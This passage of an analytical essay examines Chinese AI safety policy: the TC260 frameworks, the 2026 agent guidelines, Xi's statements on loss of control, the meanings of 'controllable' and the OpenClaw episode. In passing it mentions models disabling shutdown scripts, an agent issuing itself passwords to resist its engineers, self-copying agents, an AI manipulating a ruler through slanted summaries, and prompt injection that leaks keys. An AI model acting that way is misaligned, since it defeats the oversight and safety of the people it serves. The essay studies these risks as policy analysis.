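These documents still address political content. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's focus on "information content risks" in version 2.0 as unwavering and expect content controls to remain prominent. In version 3.0, the entry just before the one on disobedient models covers attackers who insert instructions into a model's input to make it output illegal information (违法信息). Another entry warns that false or biased training data can affect a model's values and lead it to output such information. In China, "illegal information"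 includes the political content that the 2023 regulation bans, along with much that has nothing to do with politics. Version 3.0 therefore lists forbidden answers and refusal to shut down as separate entries in the same list of model risks. This is some evidence that the drafters can distinguish political control from human control of a machine, even if the policy word "controllable" (可控) blurs the two elsewhere.

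### What force the framework has

TC260 presented version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Research institutes and companies worked on it, as did two bodies close to the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

Wen calls version 3.0 "not mandatory" in the English version of his interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), so Mills is wrong to write that it "mandates" content and data controls. Wen adds that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. This means its advice is not entirely optional, but a company would not break a law by ignoring the advice on runaway agents.

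Officials also lack some of the means to check. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at the cyberspace academy described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators re-examine a sample. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said more frankly in the same article that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safety guardrails. Without guardrail tests, the regulator would have to rely on a company's assurance that its model stays within its limits.

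### Planning for AI emergencies

Other parts of the state have planned for emergencies caused by AI systems. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) infer in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, by which they mean events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

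The inference is plausible, but the list only weakly supports it. It also includes network data security, and data breaches rarely cause deaths. Officials might want to monitor AI incidents because of leaks, fraud or rumours, without having a runaway system in mind. The plan also organises the work of government and doesn't set rules for AI developers to follow.

TC260 has written a more specific guide for companies. It sorts incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, tampered models and backdoors into ten categories, taken from a 2023 standard, and four levels of severity. TC260 released a draft in December 2024. Three months earlier, scientists and policy scholars including Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan had signed an international statement calling on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. The guide's final version came out in September 2025, the same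 month as Framework 2.0.

The guide follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. For example, a company's customer-service agent might begin sending commands to a supplier's computers. Under the guide, the company should already have prepared for such a case, and automated monitoring of the agent's inputs and outputs should reveal the commands. Staff would then respond according to the incident's severity, restore the service, and review how they handled it.

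This works if the company notices in time and can still reach the agent. If the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, the later phases may come too late. Zhang and colleagues therefore emphasize the first two phases, and compare their approach to building codes that prevent fires. They propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to specific precautions if a model crosses a threshold. In their view, China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, and mechanisms for preventing catastrophe remain underdeveloped, but they think regulators could extend the existing assessment, monitoring and reporting duties.

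### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The CAC addressed the problem more directly in May 2026, when it issued joint guidelines on AI agents. These list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over decisions that an agent makes on its own.

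"Operational loss of control" is a more modest idea than the scenario in the 2024 framework. It appears in a list with data poisoning and software flaws, so it seems to mean a fault that arises while an agent is working, and the agent need not be self-aware or want power. That arguably makes the idea more useful, because developers can look for such faults in today's products.

The rule about final decisions is hard to apply. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and approving each one could take a user as much effort as doing the work. But a user who approves only the result may find that an early step can't be undone. People also need a way to enforce their decisions. The power company's engineers had the authority to stop their agent, but it had issued itself new passwords. For loss of control, the guidelines' instruction to intervene and block is therefore more important,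 because it concerns what developers build into an agent.

Reuters describes the guidelines as part of a move from principles to "more specific rules", which fits their content. But as guidelines, they don't have the standing of the 2023 regulation on generative AI, under which the authorities can suspend a service. Outside oversight would also be limited. China's standards allow a developer to commission a safety assessment from a third party, but China has not proposed anything like the independent monitors inside AI companies that the American company Anthropic has advocated.

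### What Xi said and when

Xi had a chance to raise loss of control in April 2025, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At such sessions, an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to make AI safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

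Most of the speech was about catching up with foreign competitors in chips, software and basic research. Xi used "controllable" there too, but in the phrase 自主可控, which means China should not depend on foreigners for its AI hardware and software. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

The Politburo study session of January 30, 2026 was about "future industries". The speaker, Yu Xiaohui, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. Xi asked for regulation that gives new industries room to move (放得活) and still governs them well (管得好), and he wanted officials to guard against "related risks". The official summary, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, mentions neither AI nor loss of control.

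Xi's tone was harsher by the summer. On July 8 he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong. The image fits many kinds of harm, including job losses and fraud, but it doesn't imply that AI could escape human control.

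Nine days later, Xi addressed loss of control explicitly in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026). He said that AI should be a trusted tool and remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end, he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English text has "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which omits the link between the pace of AI and the urgency of the measures.

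Accounts differ on when Xi took up the issue. Zhang and colleagues read his April 2025 remarks as a call to prepare for emergencies caused by AI, including an AI that evades its creators and gathers power. Reuters dates the concern at the highest level to July 2026. The wording supports the later date, because the April remarks asked for early warning and emergency response in general, which could refer to a runaway system but equally to cyberattacks or political rumours. The Shanghai keynote is the earliest of these statements that clearly applies 失控 to AI. Even if Xi also used the word on July 8, that would move the date by only nine days.

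The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), keeps Xi's phrase about human control but omits his sentence on forestalling loss of control. This is probably ordinary shortening, since a full English text exists, but someone who read only the summary could conclude that Xi had not mentioned the risk by name.

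### From the committee to Xi and back

Some of the language Xi used in Shanghai had appeared earlier in TC260's work. The committee made "preventing loss of control" a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the phrase. He also warned of "inherent" (内生) and "derivative" (衍生) risks. These terms sound technical for a head of state and match the framework's categories. His speechwriters may have taken them from TC260, or both may have drawn on the same advisers.

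After Shanghai, the direction of borrowing reversed, and Framework 3.0 took wording from the keynote. Its principle on loss of control repeats a long passage word for word, from the call for laws and early-warning systems to the demand that AI always remain under human control. The framework also uses the heading of the keynote's section on risk as a guiding principle. The core of the repeated passage, on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, goes back to Xi's Politburo speech of April 2025.

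Because of this borrowing, a count of official texts that call for human control could be misleading. It would include both the keynote and Framework 3.0, even though the framework partly copies the keynote on this point. The text box about models that disabled their shutdown scripts is better evidence of the drafters' own worries, because it did not come from the speech. Still, Xi's endorsement gives officials who already cared about the problem a safe phrase to cite when they ask for rules or money.

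### Which commitments bind anyone

The Cybersecurity Law is the strongest binding text on AI risk in general. An update in October 2025 added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. According to Mills, the changes took effect on January 1, 2026 and raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. The law's broad terms could support detailed rules on loss of control, but they don't specify which tests a developer must run or what a model must do when someone orders it to stop.

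More specific binding rules deal with other problems. The 2023 regulation on generative AI covers what public-facing services tell their users. Interim measures on human-like AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, require providers to tell users they are talking to a machine and prohibit virtual intimate relationships for minors. These rules protect people from deception and dependence, but a company could fully comply with them while running an agent it couldn't shut down.

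Evaluations for catastrophic risk are so far voluntary in China, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators start to require them. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication but did not publish the results.

The Chinese government may yet turn some of these recommendations into law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. A law or mandatory standard might cover every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement, since Framework 3.0 asks companies to build safety into all of them. Until a binding rule includes the recommendations on loss of control, a developer who disregards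 them risks mainly the displeasure of the CAC, which also handles the filing of the developer's chatbots.

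## What "controllable" means in Chinese AI policy

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called for "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development, seven years before TC260 described an AI escaping human control. The planners' worries in that passage of the plan included jobs, privacy, law and ethics, economic security and social stability. They didn't explain who should be able to control what, and officials have since used "controllable" (可控) in at least four senses.

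### Four senses of one word

In one sense, "controllable" means independent of foreign suppliers. The set phrase is 自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable", where "autonomous" refers to China rather than to a machine. Xi applied the phrase to AI hardware and software in his Politburo speech of April 25, 2025. A Huawei chip meets this requirement, but a better chip from the American company Nvidia doesn't, because the US government can stop the sale. The requirement doesn't cover how the model running on the chip behaves.

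可控 can also mean secure against attack. On October 16, 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that new export rules would help ensure that AI technology is 安全可控 (safe, or secure, and controllable). The spokesperson's explanation was about AI that generates malicious code, which attackers could use against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems.

It is harder to show that 可控 ("controllable") itself means political obedience. In September 2021, nine Party and government bodies, including the CAC and the Party's propaganda department, set goals for the algorithms that recommend posts and videos online. In one sentence, they called for algorithms to have a "correct" orientation, be full of "positive energy" and develop in a "safe and controllable" (安全可控) way. They worded the political demand separately from 可控, although a company could reasonably conclude from the sentence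 that a controllable algorithm is a politically reliable one. The 2023 regulation on generative AI also words the demand separately, requiring "core socialist values" in Article 4 without using 可控 there.

In the sense closest to loss of control as defined at the start, "controllable" (可控) means that humans command the machine. A committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology used the word this way in its ethical norms for AI, also in September 2021. Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), it wrote that people have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and that AI must always remain under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai nearly five years later.

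An AI system can be controllable in some of these senses and not in others. A Chinese agent could run on Huawei chips, resist hackers and never mention the killings of 1989, but copy itself to a rented server when its operators tell it to stop. It would be controllable in every sense except human command. An American model that stops whenever anyone asks, and will discuss 1989 with any user, is controllable in the sense that matters for loss of control, though it is neither domestically made nor politically obedient.

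### Safety, security and the missing definition

The word 安全, which usually accompanies 可控, is also ambiguous because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). It appears in the Chinese names of the Ministry of State Security (国家安全部) and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), and in the term for political security (政治安全).

安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator into English has to choose. Many English readers associate "AI safety" with research on how to stop AI from doing harm on its own, and "AI security" with spies and hackers. Translating 安全可控 as "safe and controllable" makes the commerce ministry's remark about malicious code sound like a worry about losing control of AI, while "secure and controllable" would make a real warning about losing control of AI sound like one about foreign agents. Both translations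 are acceptable, but neither shows the English reader that the Chinese writer left the meaning open.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "loss of control" of AI in the Chinese literature. Writers generally define control first and treat anything that falls short of it as a loss of control.

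If that is how the term works, then every ambiguity in "control" carries over to "loss of control" (失控). An American ban on chip sales, a break-in at a data centre, a chatbot that writes dissident leaflets and an agent that won't stop could all count. A Chinese author who uses 失控 may mean something precise, but readers can't tell what from the word alone.

This is why Rebecca Arcesati is cautious about Xi's July 2026 speech in her contribution to the DigiChina collection. She considers his explicit use of 失控 new and important, and thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But she isn't sure that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it, meaning whether an AI's goals match what its developers intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is one hint that they might, since a flaw in a model's design would be inherent.

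Arcesati also points to an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A hospital whose doctors approve whatever a diagnostic system suggests might fail by that standard, even if the system would stop when told to. So even a sentence that is clearly about human control of machines may not be about machines that resist control.

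### A test for any sentence

A reader can resolve many of these ambiguities by asking who is supposed to be in control, what they are supposed to control, and what failure would look like. The last question is usually the most useful, because officials tend to be vague about control but more concrete about what they want to prevent.

In a speech to the Security Council in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, called for ensuring "that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Zhang was talking about human command of AI, which would fail if nobody could press the stop button or if it didn't work. He spoke seven months before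 TC260's first sentence on deceptive or self-copying AI, but he was addressing foreign diplomats and his words placed no duty on Chinese developers.

In the commerce ministry's answers of October 2026, the spokesperson used similar wording with a different meaning, saying that China manages certain exports to guard against "loss of control of technology and improper proliferation" (技术失控和不当扩散). Here the Chinese state is trying to control where technology goes, and it loses control when the wrong people get it. The phrase can hardly mean that a machine escapes its operators, because the technologies in question were AI, biomedicine and solar power.

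A third sentence, from the same set of answers, is harder to classify. The ministry wanted to control malicious-code technology to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). As in Zhang's speech, humanity is supposed to control AI. But the danger the spokesperson described was "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtaining the technology. That is misuse, because a criminal who aims such a tool at a power station still controls it. The technology generates code autonomously, so officials may also have imagined malware that spreads further than its makers intended, but they didn't say so. The most likely explanation is that the drafters took an approved phrase from Xi's keynote and attached it to a policy with a different purpose.

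### The October 2026 export controls

China's policy shows what "controllable" means better than the phrase itself does. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) covers 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It invited comments until November 15. In the meantime, exporters have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign entity take over its owner. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

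Most of the thresholds below come from 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article on the draft for the magazine South Reviews.

| Technology | What brings it under the draft | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Training on the state's "core data" | Ban |
| Large models | Training on "important data", a less sensitive legal class | Restriction |
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ computing operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top ten | Restriction |
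| Agents that plan | Tasks split into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps | Restriction |
| Agents that work together | At least 60 at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency | Restriction |
| Agents that use tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing and 90% success in combining three or more | Restriction |
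| High-performing agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Special design or main use for such settings | Ban |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | The technology itself | Ban |

The exemptions matter as much as the thresholds. Foreigners can still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, because the model stays on the company's servers. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is outside the rules, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. 荣 applies the rules to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are exempt because anyone can already download them, but ERNIE 5.0 is restricted because it is closed.

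Some evidence suggests that the draft is about dangerous AI. The ban on malicious-code generators and the restriction on AI that helps find software flaws target harmful abilities. Computing power is a common proxy for danger, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety also uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations. By July, officials had discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reads those talks as a sign of growing concern about what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos worry Beijing.

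But the rest of the design fits this motive poorly. The draft makes open release easy and restricts closed models. Officials who mainly feared what a powerful model might do would worry most about open release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The top-ten rule is also odd as a safety measure. A model that can help attack a power grid doesn't lose that ability when ten better models appear, although it adds less to the danger once attackers have something better. And none of the thresholds for agents measures whether an agent obeys, so one that ignores orders to stop could be exported freely if it failed too many of its tasks.

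Concern about valuable technology leaking explains these features much better. Technology that is already public can't leak, and a model that has fallen out of the top ten is no longer worth guarding. The ministry promised to take outdated technologies off the list. Every event that triggers registration is a way for know-how to leave the country. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion or more. Chinese authorities forbade the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 says the new phase of Chinese AI governance puts "technology sovereignty" first.

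State media presented the draft in much the same way. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies and national security among the draft's aims. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said regular updates to the catalogue help stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

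The ministry also seems to use 可控 to mean that a Chinese company keeps hold of the model. A company that installs a restricted model abroad needs a licence, but the spokesperson said the licence can be automatic where risks are "relatively controllable" (风险相对可控), as when the company uses its own cloud overseas. The model would behave the same on someone else's computers, but the Chinese company might not keep hold of it. Using the company's own cloud also helps keep the model under human command, because whoever runs the servers can switch them off, but the same ministry would let the company publish the model for anyone to run.

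Dependence on foreign technology explains the least about the draft. Export controls do nothing to replace the American chips that Chinese developers still want, and the draft offers automatic licences to companies that have their chips made abroad. If dependence matters here at all, it is other countries' dependence on China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that popular open-source models give China a rare chance to make the world rely on its technology, and the exemptions keep that chance open. The draft is therefore mostly about leakage, with a few items about misuse. It gives very little evidence of whether Chinese officials fear AI that escapes human control, since they may well fear it and deal with it elsewhere.

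### Two ways for outsiders to go wrong

A foreign reader who takes "controllable" to mean "won't escape" will read fear of runaway AI into the 2017 plan, Xi's remarks about domestic chips and the export controls. The MIRI memo, which compiles statements by Chinese officials and scientists to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, is more careful. Its quotations from Xi and Zhang Jun are about human control, and MIRI's statement that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control" is close to Arcesati's interpretation.

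The memo is weaker as evidence of how much the government shares MIRI's particular fear. It cites Premier Li Qiang's call for a global governance framework and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 against reckless competition among countries. An official could say either without having thought about machines that resist shutdown. The most alarming quotations come from scientists. Zeng Yi told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, so their views may reach officials, but they don't speak for the government. The memo also doesn't discuss other possible motives for these statements.

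The DigiChina commentators focus mostly on those motives. Xiaomeng Lu takes the change in Xi's rhetoric seriously but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Arcesati wants to see whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or just tighter control of the industry. These last two comments are the most useful because they name things that outsiders can check. MIRI and the commentators mostly agree about what Xi said but differ over how much to infer from it.

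Chinese talk of AI safety is not always about censorship. 安全 does cover political security, and officials do test chatbots for forbidden answers. But Zhang Jun's stop button would be useless for censorship, and Framework 3.0's passage on models that disabled their shutdown scripts would be a strange way to disguise political control. Readers who dismiss these passages make the same mistake as credulous readers: they decide what a word means before looking at the sentence.

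### How much a phrase should change one's mind

Probability gives a way to say how much a sentence is worth as evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds on whether a certain official fears runaway AI. The official then says that AI must be "safe and controllable". An official with the fear would say this with probability 0.95, and one without it with probability 0.90, because the phrase serves equally well for chips, hackers and censorship. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new probability that the official has the fear:

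0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The analyst has moved from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the official had instead called for tests of whether models obey an order to shut down. An official with the fear might say this with probability 0.6, and one without it with probability 0.2:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

A fearful official is less likely to make the specific remark than the vague one, but the specific remark is much better evidence of fear. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a fearful official is to make the remark than one without the fear, and a fearful official is three times as likely to make the specific one.

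Repeated use of the vague phrase may add little evidence, because Chinese officials copy approved wording from one another. Ten independent uses would raise the probability to about 63%, but if nine of the ten are copies, the analyst has learned little more than from the first and should stay close to 51%. The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. An analyst who began at 20% would reach only 43% after the specific remark, so two governments could read the same sentence, both reason correctly, and still disagree about what Beijing believes.

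We can't assign exact probabilities to real statements, but we can judge whether a statement is more likely to come from an official who fears losing control of AI than from one who doesn't. Zhang's mention of a stop button is stronger evidence of fear because it is specific. It is also weakened by his wish to make a good impression on other governments, since a diplomat without that fear could say the same thing for that reason. A detailed test in a technical standard for Chinese companies would be stronger evidence, because it costs money and impresses few foreigners.

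A government that wants to know whether a rival shares its fear of losing control of AI should therefore give little weight to whether the rival says "controllable" and more to which failures it describes and what it gives up to prevent them. A government that misjudges this may count on restraint that never comes, because the rival did not share its fear, or overlook a real fear and pass up an agreement that both sides wanted.

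AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026. The talks offer a chance to ask Chinese officials directly what they mean by "controllable." The two sides will also need to agree on what counts as an incident. If a thief copies a Chinese model's parameters, a Chinese official might call it loss of control of technology, while an American safety researcher would call it theft. The researcher would most want to hear about an agent disabling its own shutdown script inside a laboratory, even if nothing had leaked and no one had attacked anything.

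## Does fear for Party rule lead to fear of AI escaping control?

The Party's own insecurity is the obvious place to look for the origin of China's official worry about runaway AI. The carry-over argument runs as follows:

1. The Party tolerates no rival centre of power.
2. An AI that pursued its own ends, and that nobody could stop, would be such a rival.
3. China's leaders think an AI of this kind is possible, even in a Chinese laboratory.
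4. They therefore fear losing control of AI earlier and more strongly than they otherwise would.

Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale Law School, supports the claim about rivals in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. He writes that personal freedoms grew enormously along with the private economy, but that the authorities have consistently refused to allow independent organising. Rich businessmen are not exempt from political control. In 2020 the authorities suspended the stock-market launch of Ant, Jack Ma's financial company, and Ma then stayed out of public view for about five years. Such a party ought to worry more about an AI that has money, copies of itself and the ability to persuade people than it did about Ma.

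It is harder to show that Chinese leaders see AI this way, because they say little in public about what they expect AI to become.

### Musk's warning in Beijing

Elon Musk visited China for three days at the end of May 2023 and warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take power from the Party. He described the visit in July on a live audio call with two members of the US Congress, which Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. Musk believed the leaders had taken the warning seriously, because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". He thought Beijing was concerned about the risk and was regulating AI for that reason.

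The CAC had released a draft of the 2023 regulation on generative AI in April, and according to AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023), officials had already told Musk during his visit that new rules were coming. The regulation's publication the day after the call therefore doesn't show that his warning prompted it. The final text contains nothing about an AI that takes power, so if the warning worried Chinese leaders, that worry had no visible effect on the rules they were finishing at the time.

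Musk's is also the only published account of the conversation, and he was guessing at what the officials thought. They may have agreed with him out of politeness, and his car factory in Shanghai gave him reason to speak well of them. If his account is accurate, senior officials heard the argument almost nine months before TC260 first mentioned AI that might copy itself, but they heard it from him. A party preoccupied with rivals might have raised the subject first if it already saw autonomous AI as one. Its leaders may have done so, but nobody has published their side of the conversation.

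### Harari on capturing a dictator

In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a more detailed account of how an AI could take over a dictatorship. He points out that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers never fell to democratic revolutions but always had to fear their own subordinates. An autocrat who gives AI systems too much power may become the puppet of a new and very able subordinate. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a highly centralised state it would need to manipulate only one paranoid leader.

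Suppose a ruler has an AI system summarise his intelligence reports, and the summaries repeatedly make the defence minister look disloyal. The ruler dismisses the minister, then the generals who defended him, until nobody near him can check the summaries. The system has never refused an order and its off switch works, but the ruler doesn't want to use it.

Harari argues that dictators are vulnerable to an AI takeover, but he doesn't show that they fear one. In another conversation, he said the only thing missing for such a takeover is for people higher up to trust the algorithm enough. The ruler least worried about his AI is therefore in the most danger. Harari does say that dictators have every reason not to build a machine that could overpower them and that they couldn't restrain, but he cites no dictator who has acted on this. He also thinks AI could make centralised rule work better,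 because it can process information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. That would give a ruler a reason to let AI make more decisions.

China only partly fits Harari's picture. Xi has concentrated a great deal of power in his own hands, but he governs through competing ministries and Party bodies. Some of them would notice if an AI system began to steer appointments, though they might be slow to say so.

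### A fearful party can still trust its own AI

A ruler who fears rivals will worry about who controls AI before he worries about whether AI might act on its own. Most of the political danger that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, describes comes from hostile people who use AI. The natural remedy is more domestic AI that the regime controls, so a regime can be very anxious about AI and respond by building it faster. When Xi said in 2017 that AI must be "controllable", he meant that China should produce it at home under the government's authority, according to The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026).

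The Party may also expect to control technology because it usually has. Bequelin argues that in Chinese political thinking, AI is an instrument and the Party is in charge of its effects on society, because the Party leads everything. The internet threatened the Party's control of information in the 1990s, so the authorities built the censorship system alongside the network. Commercial platforms later gathered personal data on a huge scale, and the state learned to obtain it. Officials who remember this could reasonably expect to control AI too.

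However, controlling an agent that makes its own decisions is different from controlling a network of cameras. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, as saying that machines can't become intelligent if they completely obey human control, and that people must give them some freedom and initiative. If leaders accept his view, their success in controlling the internet gives them little reassurance that they can control AI.

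Leaders may fear runaway AI and still decide that falling behind is more dangerous. A government adviser told The Economist that the Party would put its technological goals first if it had to choose, and that it regards winning the AI race as "life or death". Bequelin traces this attitude to the foreign powers that carved up a technologically weak China in the nineteenth century, and to the 1991 war in Iraq, which showed Chinese officers how far behind the Americans they were. A more recent lesson came from American restrictions on the technology company Huawei; openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* dates them from 2019. The Party also relies on economic growth to keep people content.

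All of these are worries about regime security, and they push the Party to hurry. So even if the Party's insecurity makes it fear runaway AI, the same insecurity gives it a reason to accept the risk. We can learn more about which motive is stronger from cases in which officials had to choose between spreading a technology and restraining it. They faced such a choice in the spring of 2026.

### What officials feared about OpenClaw

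OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It takes control of a user's computer and does jobs such as managing social media accounts or watching share prices. In March 2026, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed, and dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools.

According to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026), some users soon complained that their agents had given company financial data and personal information to strangers, and others ran up large bills by leaving agents running. Luo, a consultant in Shanghai, asked Tencent's version to sort his files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients. The error was serious, but nothing in his account suggests that the tool resisted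 a command to stop.

The authorities restricted OpenClaw mainly inside the state. Government agencies, state-owned companies and the largest banks received notices telling them not to install it on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees also had to keep it off personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices did not go as far as a ban. Private citizens could still use OpenClaw, and some local governments subsidized it. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and a district of Shenzhen offered subsidies of up to 4 million yuan.

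Most of the official reasons were about hacking and data leaks. On March 10 the national cyber emergency response team, which works under the CAC, warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings made it easy for attackers to take over a computer. It said attackers could also hide instructions in a web page that made the agent leak its owner's system keys, or offer plugins that stole passwords. A day later, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which included limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it as few privileges as possible, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026).

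The Ministry of State Security (MSS) published its own safety manual on March 17. The manual added a concern about public order, warning that someone could hijack agents to spread disinformation on social media and commit fraud. This was the most political of the warnings, and it was about people misusing agents.

The emergency response team said that OpenClaw might misunderstand a command and delete important information from a user's emails, which is close to what happened to Luo. The MSS said that the agent's ability to act by itself would make a break-in worse. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarises the danger as device takeover, data theft and manipulation "if compromised". Guidelines of March 22 told companies to have humans oversee high-risk actions, which would help against both hackers and mistakes. None of these warnings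 describes an agent that evades its owner for its own purposes.

This is not what we would expect if fear for Party rule carried over into fear of losing control of AI. The MSS, the agency here most clearly devoted to protecting the regime, spoke a week after the technical agencies and mostly repeated their concerns. Security agencies in Western Australia and Singapore issued warnings about OpenClaw on similar grounds, so the concerns weren't peculiar to one-party rule. A ban that covers soldiers' families does suggest a fear of espionage, but democracies also have secrets to protect.

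The episode is a limited test, though. OpenClaw was too weak to rival anyone, so officials could dismiss it as a threat to the Party and still fear a more capable successor. Advice to the public also has to focus on things people can do, such as changing a setting. Later events give slightly more support to the idea that officials worry about autonomy. The Economist reports that within weeks the government asked a group of experts to propose safety standards and rules for how agents behave. The May guidelines on agents then listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. Officials thus became more explicit about autonomy after many people had used an autonomous product and some had been harmed by it.

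### The theory journal's idea of human control

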